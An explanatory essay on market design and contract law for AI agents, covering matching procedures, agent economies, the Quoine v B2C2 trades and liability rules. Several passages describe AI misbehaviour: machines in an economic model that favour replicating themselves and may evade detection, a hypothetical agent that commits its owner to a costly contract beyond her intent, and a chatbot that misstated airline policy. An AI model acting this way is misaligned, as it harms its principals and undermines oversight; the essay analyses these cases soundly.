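One such design is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Versions of it now match new doctors with hospitals and pupils with schools. Suppose three nurses apply to three hospitals with one vacancy each. Each nurse ranks all the hospitals from best to worst, and each hospital ranks all the nurses the same way.

| Nurse | Nurse's ranking | Hospital | Hospital's ranking |
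| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | City, Hill, Lake | City | Cal, Bo, Ada |
| Bo | City, Lake, Hill | Hill | Ada, Bo, Cal |
| Cal | Hill, City, Lake | Lake | Ada, Cal, Bo |

A computer then works through the rankings.

1. Each nurse applies to their first choice, so Ada and Bo apply to City and Cal applies to Hill. City prefers Bo, so it keeps him provisionally and rejects Ada. Hill keeps Cal for now.
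2. Ada applies to Hill, which prefers her to Cal and rejects him.
3. Cal applies to City, which prefers him to Bo and rejects Bo.
4. Bo applies to Lake, which still has its vacancy. Everyone now has a place, and the provisional matches become final: Ada goes to Hill, Bo to Lake and Cal to City.

The result is stable, meaning that no nurse and hospital both prefer each other to their matches. Ada would prefer City, for example, but City prefers Cal. If the hospitals had made final decisions in the first step, City would have hired Bo and Hill would have hired Cal, leaving Ada with Lake. Ada and Hill would then both have wanted to break their agreements.

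A nurse can never get a better hospital by submitting a false ranking, though a hospital may get better nurses that way. An agent applying on a nurse's behalf therefore needs an accurate ranking but no bargaining skill. In Project Deal, people represented by the weaker model got worse prices, but in this matching system an agent that bargains poorly does as well as one that bargains well.

Stability keeps some nurses from getting jobs they would prefer. If Ada and Cal swapped places, both would get their first choice and Bo would stay where he is. The procedure doesn't allow this, because City prefers Bo to Ada and Bo prefers City to Lake. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance allows the swap if Bo waives his claim to a job at City.

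### Why people leave their lists unsorted

A list of three is easy to rank, but a travelling nurse in the United States may have thousands of short contracts to choose from. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 online workers to rank 50 short paid tasks that appeared in random order. Sorting a random list of 50 takes about 39 moves if none are wasted, but the submitted lists were on average only about 19 moves from the original order. Most participants moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest where it was.

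The problem persisted when the stakes were higher. Teams of MBA students ranked 31 company projects, knowing they would spend a semester on one of them, and many teams still left their lists partly unsorted. The researchers did use deferred acceptance for these projects, with a language model scoring the students on the companies' behalf.

The online workers had also written a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. A language model turned each description into numbers. For every task, it estimated the probability p at which the worker would be indifferent between

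doing that task for certain, and a lottery that gives the favourite task with probability p and the least-liked task otherwise.

A task with p = 0.7 is close to the favourite, and one with p = 0.1 is barely better than the worst. Unlike a ranking, these numbers measure how much a worker prefers one task to another. The model can also score a new task without asking the worker.

To test the model's numbers, Rusak and colleagues simulated markets of 50 workers and assigned tasks in three ways. In the first, workers took turns in random order, each getting the best remaining task on their own list. In the second, each worker applied for a single task and got nothing if someone else won the draw for it. The third used the model's numbers and gave every worker an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task. Two days later, 704 of the workers chose among the tasks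 they had received, without knowing which method had assigned each one.

When workers' tastes rarely overlapped, about 45 percent chose the task from the single application, and the model-based method came last. When tastes overlapped heavily, the model-based method became much more popular, but the most popular task still came from the workers' own lists. Rusak and colleagues conclude that language models can make better market designs practical. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a short description can compete with a long ranking when many people want the same things. It doesn't separate the effect of the model's numbers from that of the artificial money. The researchers also took each worker's favourite from their own list, so the model never had to identify it.

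Deferred acceptance guarantees a stable match only for the rankings it receives. Suppose Ada's agent mistakenly ranks Lake above Hill. After City rejects her, she applies to Lake and stays there, while Bo keeps City and Cal keeps Hill. This one error gives her the hospital she likes least, even though Hill ranked her first. The agents in Project Swap misordered about four in ten pairs. *Modeling and Solving Stable Matching under Probabilistic Preferences with Large Language Models* (2026) treats preferences as uncertain and measures stability by the expected number of pairs who would rather have each other than their assigned matches. A method that combined Gale and Shapley's procedure with probabilistic acceptance did better on this measure than standard methods.

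In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published response to Shahidi and colleagues, David Rothschild objects that researchers often compare agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal, when the fair comparison is with the person the agent would replace. If Ada has never thought about Hill and Lake, her own ranking may be no better than her agent's, and Rothschild suggests that the agent may be more useful in helping her work out what she wants. The half-sorted lists support this objection. But Rothschild also distinguishes an agent that assists from one that completes the deal. A poor shortlist would waste some of Ada's time, but if the agent completes the deal, a poor ranking could commit her to a year at Lake.

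### Do agents need a matching procedure at all?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation among agents with procedures such as deferred acceptance in simulated markets, including those for jobs, high schools and nurseries. The procedures generally led to more stable and more efficient matches.

The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. People sometimes misreport even when honesty is their best strategy, because they distrust the procedure or don't understand it. But theory did not fully predict when the agents would be honest. Lying never helps under top trading cycles, in which participants exchange places in rounds, but sometimes helps under the efficiency-adjusted variant. Even so, the agents were not always more honest under top trading cycles.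 A designer therefore has to test a procedure with the agents that will use it.

Matching may not require complete rankings. In *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), agents in a simulated Chinese marriage market met only the candidates available nearby and learned from acceptances and rejections who was likely to want them. The resulting matches compared well with classical methods in welfare and stability. Agents that learn from rejection may not need a central procedure, although this market contained only simulated people.

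### When an application costs nothing

Suppose 500 people look for work at 100 employers. Writing an application takes an evening, so each person applies for the 10 jobs they want most. Each employer gets 50 applications and reads them all in five hours, at six minutes each.

Then everyone gets an agent that applies to every employer. Each employer now receives 500 applications, which would take 50 hours to read. It still has only five hours, so it reads 50 at random. On average, 10 employers still read each person's application, but they are a random 10 instead of the 10 the person wanted most. Employers can also no longer infer from an application that the person prefers them to most other employers.

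No applicant can fix this alone. An applicant who goes back to sending 10 applications while the others send 100 can expect employers to read only one of hers. If everyone else sent 10, she could send 100 and expect about 98 to be read.

A fee for each application can restore the old pattern. Suppose an application for one of her 10 favourite jobs is worth $20 to her if the employer reads it, and any other application is worth 50 cents. With a fee of $1, she applies only for her favourites, and employers can once again read every application. But she pays $10 in total, which matters more to someone who has been out of work for a year than to someone looking for a better salary.

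A limit of 10 applications per person would have the same effect without the charge, as long as each person can have only one account. Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring people to log in doesn't stop them from opening more accounts, because someone the platform bans can register again. Stronger checks try to establish that each account belongs to a different person. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes one that scans people's irises and another that relies on their connections to people it has already verified. Requiring an iris scan from job applicants is intrusive, even if the company stores only a code derived from the scan.

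The harm can be larger than in this example. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* reports a simulation in which agents represented customers looking for contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48 to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent. If contractors had sent as many replies as before, the rate would have fallen only to about 10 percent, so they must have sent far fewer. Adding prices recovered most of the lost welfare. The size of the loss depends on how the simulation models a full inbox, and real contractors could use their own agents to sort requests.

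Websites have begun to use prices to address a related problem. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many sites, lets their owners charge agents for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues see this as an example of making market participants pay for the costs they impose on others.

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first for important decisions, such as buying a house. Rothschild argues in response that once companies rebuild their work around agents, much of the gain may come from huge numbers of trades worth less than a cent, each too small to justify a person's involvement. A $1 fee would end such a market, so the fee would have to shrink with the size of the trade.

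The other difficulty is that whoever collects the fees and checks identities can also keep competitors out. Rothschild warns that platforms which restrict communication between agents could keep their customers and capture much of the benefit. Amazon already blocks Meta's shopping agent, and one reason it gives is that the agent doesn't identify itself. An identity check run by someone other than the shop would meet that objection without letting the shop decide which agents to admit.

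### DeepMind's sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers the rules for a whole economy of agents. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade, and classifies such economies by two properties. One is whether somebody designed the economy or it emerged as people adopted agents. The other is permeability, or how much the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other.

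| | Open to the human economy | Largely sealed off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerged without a plan | Agents trade in ordinary markets alongside people | Practical obstacles happen to keep agents from trading with people |
| Designed | Agents trade under special rules, with supervised links to ordinary money | Researchers test agents where failures can do no damage outside |

The shopping agents that Amazon is fighting belong in the top left cell, and Microsoft's simulated marketplace belongs in the bottom right. Project Deal was a designed market, and it was open because employees exchanged real belongings, but a budget of $100 each limited the possible damage.

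The DeepMind researchers expect a vast and open agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes. They argue for steering it largely because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one, so people have to build the safeguards in advance. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents, with human oversight of its exchange into dollars, could slow the spread of such a crash. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want.

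No single company can decide how open, or permeable, the economy is. If one shop accepts only the supervised currency, its rivals can attract agents by taking ordinary payments. The paper therefore treats permeability as a collective action problem, which makes its preferred designs harder to achieve than its default.

To share scarce resources inside such an economy, the researchers adapt an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed as a model of fair distribution. Every user gets the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid for things like computing power, data and priority in a queue. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if it passes the envy test, meaning no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

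Suppose Ines and Karl have 100 points each, and their agents bid for ten hours of computing and ten early slots at a shared laboratory. Ines values an hour three times as much as a slot, and Karl values a slot three times as much as an hour. If each hour and each slot costs 10 points, Ines buys all the hours and Karl buys all the slots. Neither envies the other, because each had enough points to buy what the other bought but chose differently. A single hotel room that both want is harder to allocate without envy. Whoever loses the bidding keeps their points, but will envy the winner unless those points later buy something equally good.

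Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but the researchers acknowledge that users with better agents would still have an advantage. They also suggest a version of the test that checks whether any agent would prefer another user's purchases. That version is weaker because an agent that has misread Karl's preferences may be content with a bundle he would gladly exchange. People who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, would need another way to have their preferences counted.

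### Who would set the budgets and missions

Inside a firm, the employer can give every team the same number of points, or give more to a team with an urgent deadline. A city council could do the same for its residents. In an auction among strangers in different countries, there is no obvious authority to decide who gets a budget, how large it is and how often it is renewed.

Whoever controls the exchange rate between money and points also controls how equal the budgets are. If people can buy 100 points for $10, someone who spends $1,000 adds 10,000 points to a budget that was meant to match everyone else's. A ban on buying points would help, although users could still pay one another outside the market to withdraw bids.

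The paper also proposes "mission economies", in which an agent market's rewards serve a public goal such as reducing plastic waste. It assumes that people have already chosen the mission through suitable democratic processes, but people would still have to decide what to reward. A reward for every tonne of plastic collected, for example, might lead agents to pay for collecting heavy, harmless waste and ignore the light fragments that do more damage. The researchers cite critics of earlier mission-based policies, who found that they oversimplified goals, favoured chosen industries, were too top-down and had unintended effects. Agents might follow a stated reward more predictably than companies do, but they would also pursue a badly chosen one more thoroughly.

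### When agents' mistakes move prices

Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". But if agents are imperfect, prices can stop reflecting what people want, as Hadfield and Koh warn, unless the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose 10,000 households each have an agent that buys them either tea or coffee. Half the households want tea and half want coffee, and each agent has a 10 percent chance of buying the wrong one. If the mistakes are independent, about 500 tea drinkers get coffee and about 500 coffee drinkers get tea. Total demand for tea will usually be within 60 of the correct 5,000, so producers get nearly the right signal even though about 1,000 households get the wrong drink.

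If the agents all run on a model that is biased toward coffee, their only mistakes may be buying coffee for tea drinkers. Demand for tea then falls to 4,500, and growers plant less of it even though nobody's taste has changed. A shared bias is plausible, since every model in the mock store of Allouah and colleagues favoured the top row.

Even independent errors don't cancel out when one product is more popular than another, because the more popular product has more buyers to lose. Suppose 8,000 households want tea, 2,000 want coffee, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting the wrong drink. Tea loses about 800 buyers and gains about 200, so demand for it is about 7,400 instead of 8,000.

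Mistaken choices by agents can also help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what agents choose and what people want lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A single seller has a product that costs nothing to make. It is worth $10 to 70 people, $6 to another 30 and nothing to a further 10. The seller would earn $700 by charging $10 and $600 by charging $6, so it charges $10 and the buyers gain nothing. Suppose agents then take over the buying, and wrongly value the product at $6 for 20 of the 70 and for the 10 who don't want it. Charging $10 would now bring in $500 and charging $6 would bring in $660, so the seller charges $6. The 70 people who value the product at $10 gain $280 in total, and the 10 who don't want it lose $60.

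This requires a seller with some power over the price and errors that make buyers look more sensitive to it. If the agents had treated the 30 people as if the product were worth $10 to them, each would have paid $4 too much. The example is consistent with Hadfield and Koh's warning about information, because even though the price falls, the seller sees 110 customers when only 100 want the product.

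If the direction of the errors matters this much, designers might choose it deliberately. Hadfield and Koh mention a 2023 model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI biases its recommendations to force down a monopolist's price. A buyer whose agent sometimes refuses a good product for this reason would help other buyers, but might prefer an agent that bought it.

### Machines that make more machines

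Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study a more extreme failure, in which AI affects production as well as shopping. In their model, profit-maximising firms use AI to make both goods for people and more AI. Some machines have a flaw that leads them to favour making machines like themselves over making goods.

A much cruder calculation than theirs shows why a small flaw matters. Suppose 1,000 machines each build one replacement a year and spend the rest of their time making goods. One flawed machine and its descendants each build an average of 1.1 copies a year instead, and so make fewer goods. The flawed machines equal the ordinary ones in number after about 73 years and outnumber them by more than 1,000 to one after twice that time. If energy limits the total number of machines, the flawed ones displace the others and the supply of goods falls. A variant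 that builds 1.2 copies can then displace the flawed machines in the same way. If the machines copied themselves every week instead of every year, the first flawed group would equal the ordinary machines in number in less than a year and a half.

A market could stop this if buyers recognised the flawed machines and paid less for them, but the result depends on buyers being unable to do so perfectly. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), self-promoting machines then upset any efficient allocation, and the only stable competitive equilibrium has catastrophically low consumption. Hadfield and Koh summarise the outcome by saying that human consumption falls to zero while AI produces more AI.

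The model assumes that machines help to produce other machines, that a flaw passes to the copies, that buyers can't fully detect it, and that machines compete without anyone outside the market removing the flawed ones. It describes the state in which such an economy eventually settles, which could take a long time to reach. A regulator who inspected machines would change these assumptions, but only to the extent that inspection revealed the flaw.

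In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) presents an article written with Simon Friederich that answers a similar evolutionary argument by Dan Hendrycks. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but animal breeders can select for obedience. Boudry argues that people who choose among AI systems can do the same, even in a ruthless market, but agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

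The firms in Ely and Szentes's model also choose deliberately, but they still fail. So the disagreement is largely about what the people choosing can see. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but a firm might not notice that a machine orders slightly more processors than it needs, especially if another machine does the accounts.

### Who writes the rules

In the proposals so far, people write the rules and agents act within them, but agents could probably write many of the rules too. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) suggest searching systematically for economic institutions that suit agents, because auctions, firms and service contracts developed around people, who can't be copied. They consider automated search over structured sets of rules already practical.

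Their simulation shows why someone still has to define a good result for the search. It copied the planning skill of 16 agents and ran the same 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy became an independent supplier and kept its pay. Under the second, the original owner licensed the skill, temporary programs did the work and the owner collected the money. Under the third, each copy was a successor that shared its source's duties, and whichever one did the task was paid. The agents completed each task at the same time and by the same route in every run, so only the rules determined who owned the copy, who owed the work and who got paid.

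The same choice would determine whether DeepMind's equal budgets stay equal. Someone who copies an agent 16 times would get 16 extra budgets if every copy counts as a participant, but none if only people count.

An agent could also improve the rules of the job market described earlier by simulating every application limit from 1 to 100 and reporting who finds work under each. A regulator who simply approved the agent's recommendation would have formal authority over the market but little real authority. She could keep more real authority by asking for the results of several rules and checking who loses under each.

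In the example of the three nurses, she would have to judge whether City's objection to a swap should prevail. An agent can work out that letting Ada and Cal swap hospitals gives both their first choice, and that City then gets the nurse it ranked last. Whether the objection should prevail depends on why City ranked Ada last. The hospital has a strong case if Ada lacks training that its patients need, but a weak one if its manager merely prefers nurses from a certain college. The nurses and hospitals could ask an agent to propose a rule for such cases, but it could not tell them which rule works best until they agreed on which reasons count.

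## Who is bound when software makes a contract

A market for AI agents works only if someone is bound by the deals the agents make. Under ordinary contract law, two parties are bound by a deal because they agreed to its terms. When software makes the deal, the parties may learn of it and its terms only afterward.

Courts dealt with simpler versions of this problem long before there were AI agents. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by keeping it ready to take money, and that the driver accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court concluded that insurers had to honour policies that software had issued using their criteria, even if they did not yet know about those policies. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both cases to decide a harder one, in which programs on both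 sides traded at an absurd price.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. B2C2, a trading firm, traded there using a program that placed orders with very little human involvement. In April 2017, a small oversight led to the disputed trades.

1. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that copied prices from other exchanges and placed Quoine's own orders. The program stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was off.
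2. Quoine had been responsible for about 98 percent of the trades by market-makers, the firms that keep offers to buy and sell open at all times. Over the next six days the exchange's list of open orders thinned out.
3. On 19 April the exchange's software valued customers' debts using the few orders that remained. It concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best available price.
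4. B2C2's program also had too few orders to calculate a price. It fell back on one that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code for such cases, 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
5. The programs made 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which would normally have brought in about 12.

One of the two customers had about 13.5 bitcoins in its account, and the exchange had sold about 3,000 for it. At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. Its terms made filled orders irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine had said on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not alerted users to the new term.

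### Whose knowledge counted, and when

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by only one side can undo a contract in two ways. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, there is no contract. If it only should have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

Neither side knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority examined the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They included the period after he wrote the program because a person who learns of a mistake and leaves the program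 running to profit from it should not escape the consequences.

The evidence supported Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. He meant the price to keep the program running when there were no other orders to work from, and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened then. He had not seriously expected anyone to pay it, and he learned of the fault at Quoine only after the trades. The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms. They had placed orders to buy at the best available price, and they did so. They wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that kind of mistake does not cancel a contract at common law.

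Jonathan Mance, the only one of the five judges to dissent, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He thought that anyone watching would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. He also thought that a court applying principles of fairness must be able to consider how a party behaves after discovering the mistake, including whether it tries to keep the benefit.

The majority's rule makes completed trades more dependable. By the time Quoine cancelled, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoins through nine other exchanges, and other cases could involve buyers further down the chain. The majority also pointed out that the parties could have bargained for a right to review trades but had not. But the rule partly rewards a designer for not thinking ahead. If Boonen had worked out that only a malfunction could produce a buyer at 10 bitcoins, and had kept the price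 for that reason, he might have lost. Mance's approach would have removed a windfall that nobody had bargained for, but it would also have created more doubt about which trades are final.

B2C2 won its contract claim, but the court rejected its separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoins on trust. Quoine, whose staff had forgotten to update a program, therefore had to compensate B2C2. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoins, whose price had risen sharply by then, and had left the amount of damages to be decided later.

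The majority's method depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always produce the same output from the same input. A language model may respond differently each time, and usually nobody has written its prices into the code. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should then count. The developer knows nothing about the deal, and the user may have told the agent only what to buy.

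Suppose a seller's agent mistakenly lists a $10,000 machine for $1,000. While the buyer is asleep, her agent records in its working notes that the price must be a mistake, and accepts the offer. If only human knowledge counts, the buyer may keep the machine at that price, even though there would be no contract if she had noticed the mistake and accepted the offer herself. A court could avoid this by treating what the agent recorded as known to the buyer, much as the law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. That seems fairer to the seller, although a model's notes are not always a reliable account of how it reached a decision. The Singapore court already equates wilful blindness with actual knowledge, so a buyer who told her agent to hide sellers' errors from her would probably be treated as knowing about them.

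### Rules that make automated deals binding

In the United States, most of the relevant law is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience, and their comments leave courts free to interpret "electronic agent" in a way that recognizes this ability.

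The same act lets a person undo certain mistakes, such as ordering 100 chairs instead of 10 from a company's website. She can do so only if the website gave her no chance to correct the error, she reports it promptly, and she has not benefited from the goods. But the rule covers errors that the individual makes, so a buyer whose agent mistakenly orders 100 chairs may not be able to use it.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published newer rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended the text to all states in a resolution passed without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), more than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts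 on electronic commerce, but that doesn't commit them to this one.

The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever the parties' agreed procedure points to or, if they have none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this. Article 8, which countries can leave out, provides an exception. The other party can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

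- the person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

Andon Labs' "Happy Hour", in which an agent priced a Tesla Cybertruck at $1, would probably meet both conditions, because no owner would expect such an offer and no customer could seriously think otherwise. Quoine's case is harder because article 8 doesn't specify when the other party must have known. The article points toward Mance's result if knowledge gained the next morning counts, and toward the majority's if the other party must have known when the contract was formed.

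A plausible error by a company's software is much more likely to cost the company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applying after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

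The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a new contract, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Still, a company that lets software answer customers would be unwise to assume it can disown the answers. A California law in force since January 2026 blocks a similar defence. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

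Businesses can also write their own rules, since articles 7 and 8 apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms, written for the European Law Institute, a body that proposes legal reforms. The institute had not approved the draft as of May 2026. In 2025 it adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

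### An agent told only to make money

These rules work best when a person has decided roughly what the software should do. Hadfield and Koh expect instructions to become more general, such as telling an agent to make $1 million.

Suppose the owner of the biscuit-tin firm gives an agent $20,000 of spare cash and access to the firm's email, and tells it to "make money". The agent decides to resell used office chairs and signs a three-year storage contract at $4,000 a month, or $144,000 in total. The chairs don't sell, and after five months the money is gone. The owner had expected the agent to buy shares or government bonds.

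Under section 14 of the US act, it makes no difference that she never saw the contract. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the warehouse would argue that she was using the agent to do business, so the agent's signature counts as hers. She could reply that she was not using it "for that purpose", but when the purpose is as broad as making money, it is hard to argue afterwards that a contract fell outside it.

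Article 8 would probably not help her either. Perhaps she could not reasonably have expected the contract, but the warehouse was charging a normal price to what looked like an ordinary business customer and had no reason to suspect anything. The outcome would be different if the price had been $400,000 a month or the agent had told the warehouse that its owner knew nothing about the plan.

*Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. This view would favour the owner, and it has some merit, since she never chose to rent storage in any ordinary sense. But the warehouse held the space for her and may have turned away another customer. If vague instructions released people from contracts, the owner could keep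 the deals that went well and disown the others. In principle the warehouse could disown a deal too, but it doesn't know what she told her agent.

The law on human agents instead binds a principal to what she authorised and to what her own conduct led the other side to believe she had authorised. The second rule, called apparent authority, would protect the warehouse if the owner had given the agent an email account and let it sign as the firm. This test doesn't apply directly to software, because the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense, but a court could still borrow the reasoning. The owner is better placed than the warehouse to prevent the loss, since she can set a limit before the agent starts. If the warehouse can see the limit, as a shop can with a payment mandate,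 it has no good reason to rely on a contract that exceeds it.

### A registered owner or a legal person

Courts can apply these rules only if they know who is behind an agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts, and that this makes others willing to deal with them. AI agents have no comparable system, and Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to build one.

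Under the first, every agent that makes contracts must be registered to an identified person or company that is accountable for everything the agent does. The warehouse would know whom to sue, and the owner would have a strong reason to choose a careful agent and set limits. But even a careful owner may be unable to control the agent reliably, and the law usually excuses people in that position. Even strict product liability, which makes manufacturers pay when they weren't careless, usually has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse. If the owner bears every loss, the developer also has less reason to fix a model that signs reckless contracts. A law could make the developer share the loss, but a court would then have to decide whether a bad deal came from the model or from the instruction to make money.

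Under the second, the agent becomes a legal person, as a corporation is. It can sue and be sued in its own name, and it has to hold assets that a court can seize. This would limit what the tin maker's owner could lose, and the warehouse could check the agent's balance before it signed. Courts would also not have to decide what the owner intended. But if the agent doesn't have enough assets, legal personhood mainly protects the owner. If the tribunal in Moffatt's case had accepted that the chatbot was responsible for itself, he would have won a claim against a chatbot that owned nothing.

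Suppose a deal has an even chance of earning $40,000 or losing $60,000. On average it loses $10,000, so an owner who is accountable for everything turns it down. If the agent is a legal person with only $5,000, and the owner collects its profits, her expected gain is

0.5 × $40,000 − 0.5 × $5,000 = $17,500.

The agent's creditors can expect to lose $27,500. The deal remains attractive to the owner unless the agent has to hold at least $40,000. A rule requiring that much would also tie up the money of owners whose agents only buy office supplies. Compulsory insurance might cost them less, if insurers could judge how risky an agent is.

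The owner of a failed agent could also start again with a fresh copy. Public records of broken contracts would make this harder, but Hadfield and Koh ask whether one violation, perhaps accidental, should exclude an agent permanently. They cite a model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived participants can manipulate their records. Records would therefore have to be hard to falsify, and they should probably be attached to the owner as well as the agent.

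It isn't clear that personhood for agents is worth this trouble. Someone who wants to limit her losses can already set up a company and have the agent act for it, and courts have long experience in dealing with owners who abuse companies. Some lawmakers have ruled out personhood for AI, as Utah did in 2024 when it barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting laws on access to computers when it described Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool, but treating agents as tools also leaves responsibility with people and companies. For ordinary trade, registration with a visible spending limit looks like the better starting point, because it gives the other side someone to sue without exposing the owner to unlimited losses.

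### What an agent owes its principal and the other side

A human agent has duties as well as powers. A lawyer or broker must follow the client's instructions, put the client's interests before their own and pass on important information. Software can't owe a legal duty while the law treats it only as an instrument, so its developer has to decide how it should behave, and courts and legislatures have to decide what the developer or user owes.

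Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report based on people with knowledge of the talks. The company has looked at having the user sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check back during a negotiation, and how suspicious the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

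A signed document would help in the storage dispute only if it were more specific than the instruction to make money. For example, it could require the agent to ask before committing the firm for more than a month. But if the owner signs a standard form without reading it, the document may protect the developer more than it protects her.

Anthropic's report on Project Swap, the book-trading experiment, compares agents with regulated professionals. According to Colliander, it cites American stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price and the licensing exams that brokers and advisers must pass. It suggests that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The 61 percent agreement that Anthropic measured may be good enough for trading paperbacks, but few people would accept it from an agent choosing a pension. A duty to seek the best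 price would also be difficult to apply, because a cheap agent may get a worse price even when it does its best. Human advisers also differ in skill, so a certificate could at most guarantee a minimum level of skill.

Duties to the other side can conflict with duties to the principal. In Project Swap, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with the stronger Opus improved results by six times as much. The principals therefore lost little when their agents considered others. They would probably lose more in a negotiation over price alone.

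The law requires less than this. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact to others, but ordinarily let them bluff about what their client would accept. Under this standard, an agent could claim that its client won't go above $95,000 when she would pay $100,000, but could not invent a rival offer to support the claim.

Staying silent about the other side's mistake is more often allowed. The Singapore Court of Appeal cites an English case from 2008 about the charge for keeping a ship too long in port. One side's employee miscalculated the charge by using 13 October instead of 24 October as the date unloading ended. The other side's employee noticed and said nothing. The settlement stood because the date was not a term of the contract.

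An AI agent that checks every figure in a negotiation may notice such errors far more often than a busy employee would. If it always points them out, its principal loses money that the law would let her keep, and she may switch to an agent that keeps quiet. If agents never point them out, everyone has to spend more on checking. A developer could reasonably build its agents to correct obvious errors, if it tells users so before they sign. But this standard would be stricter than the courts', and competitors would not have to follow it.

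## People as checkers of agents' work

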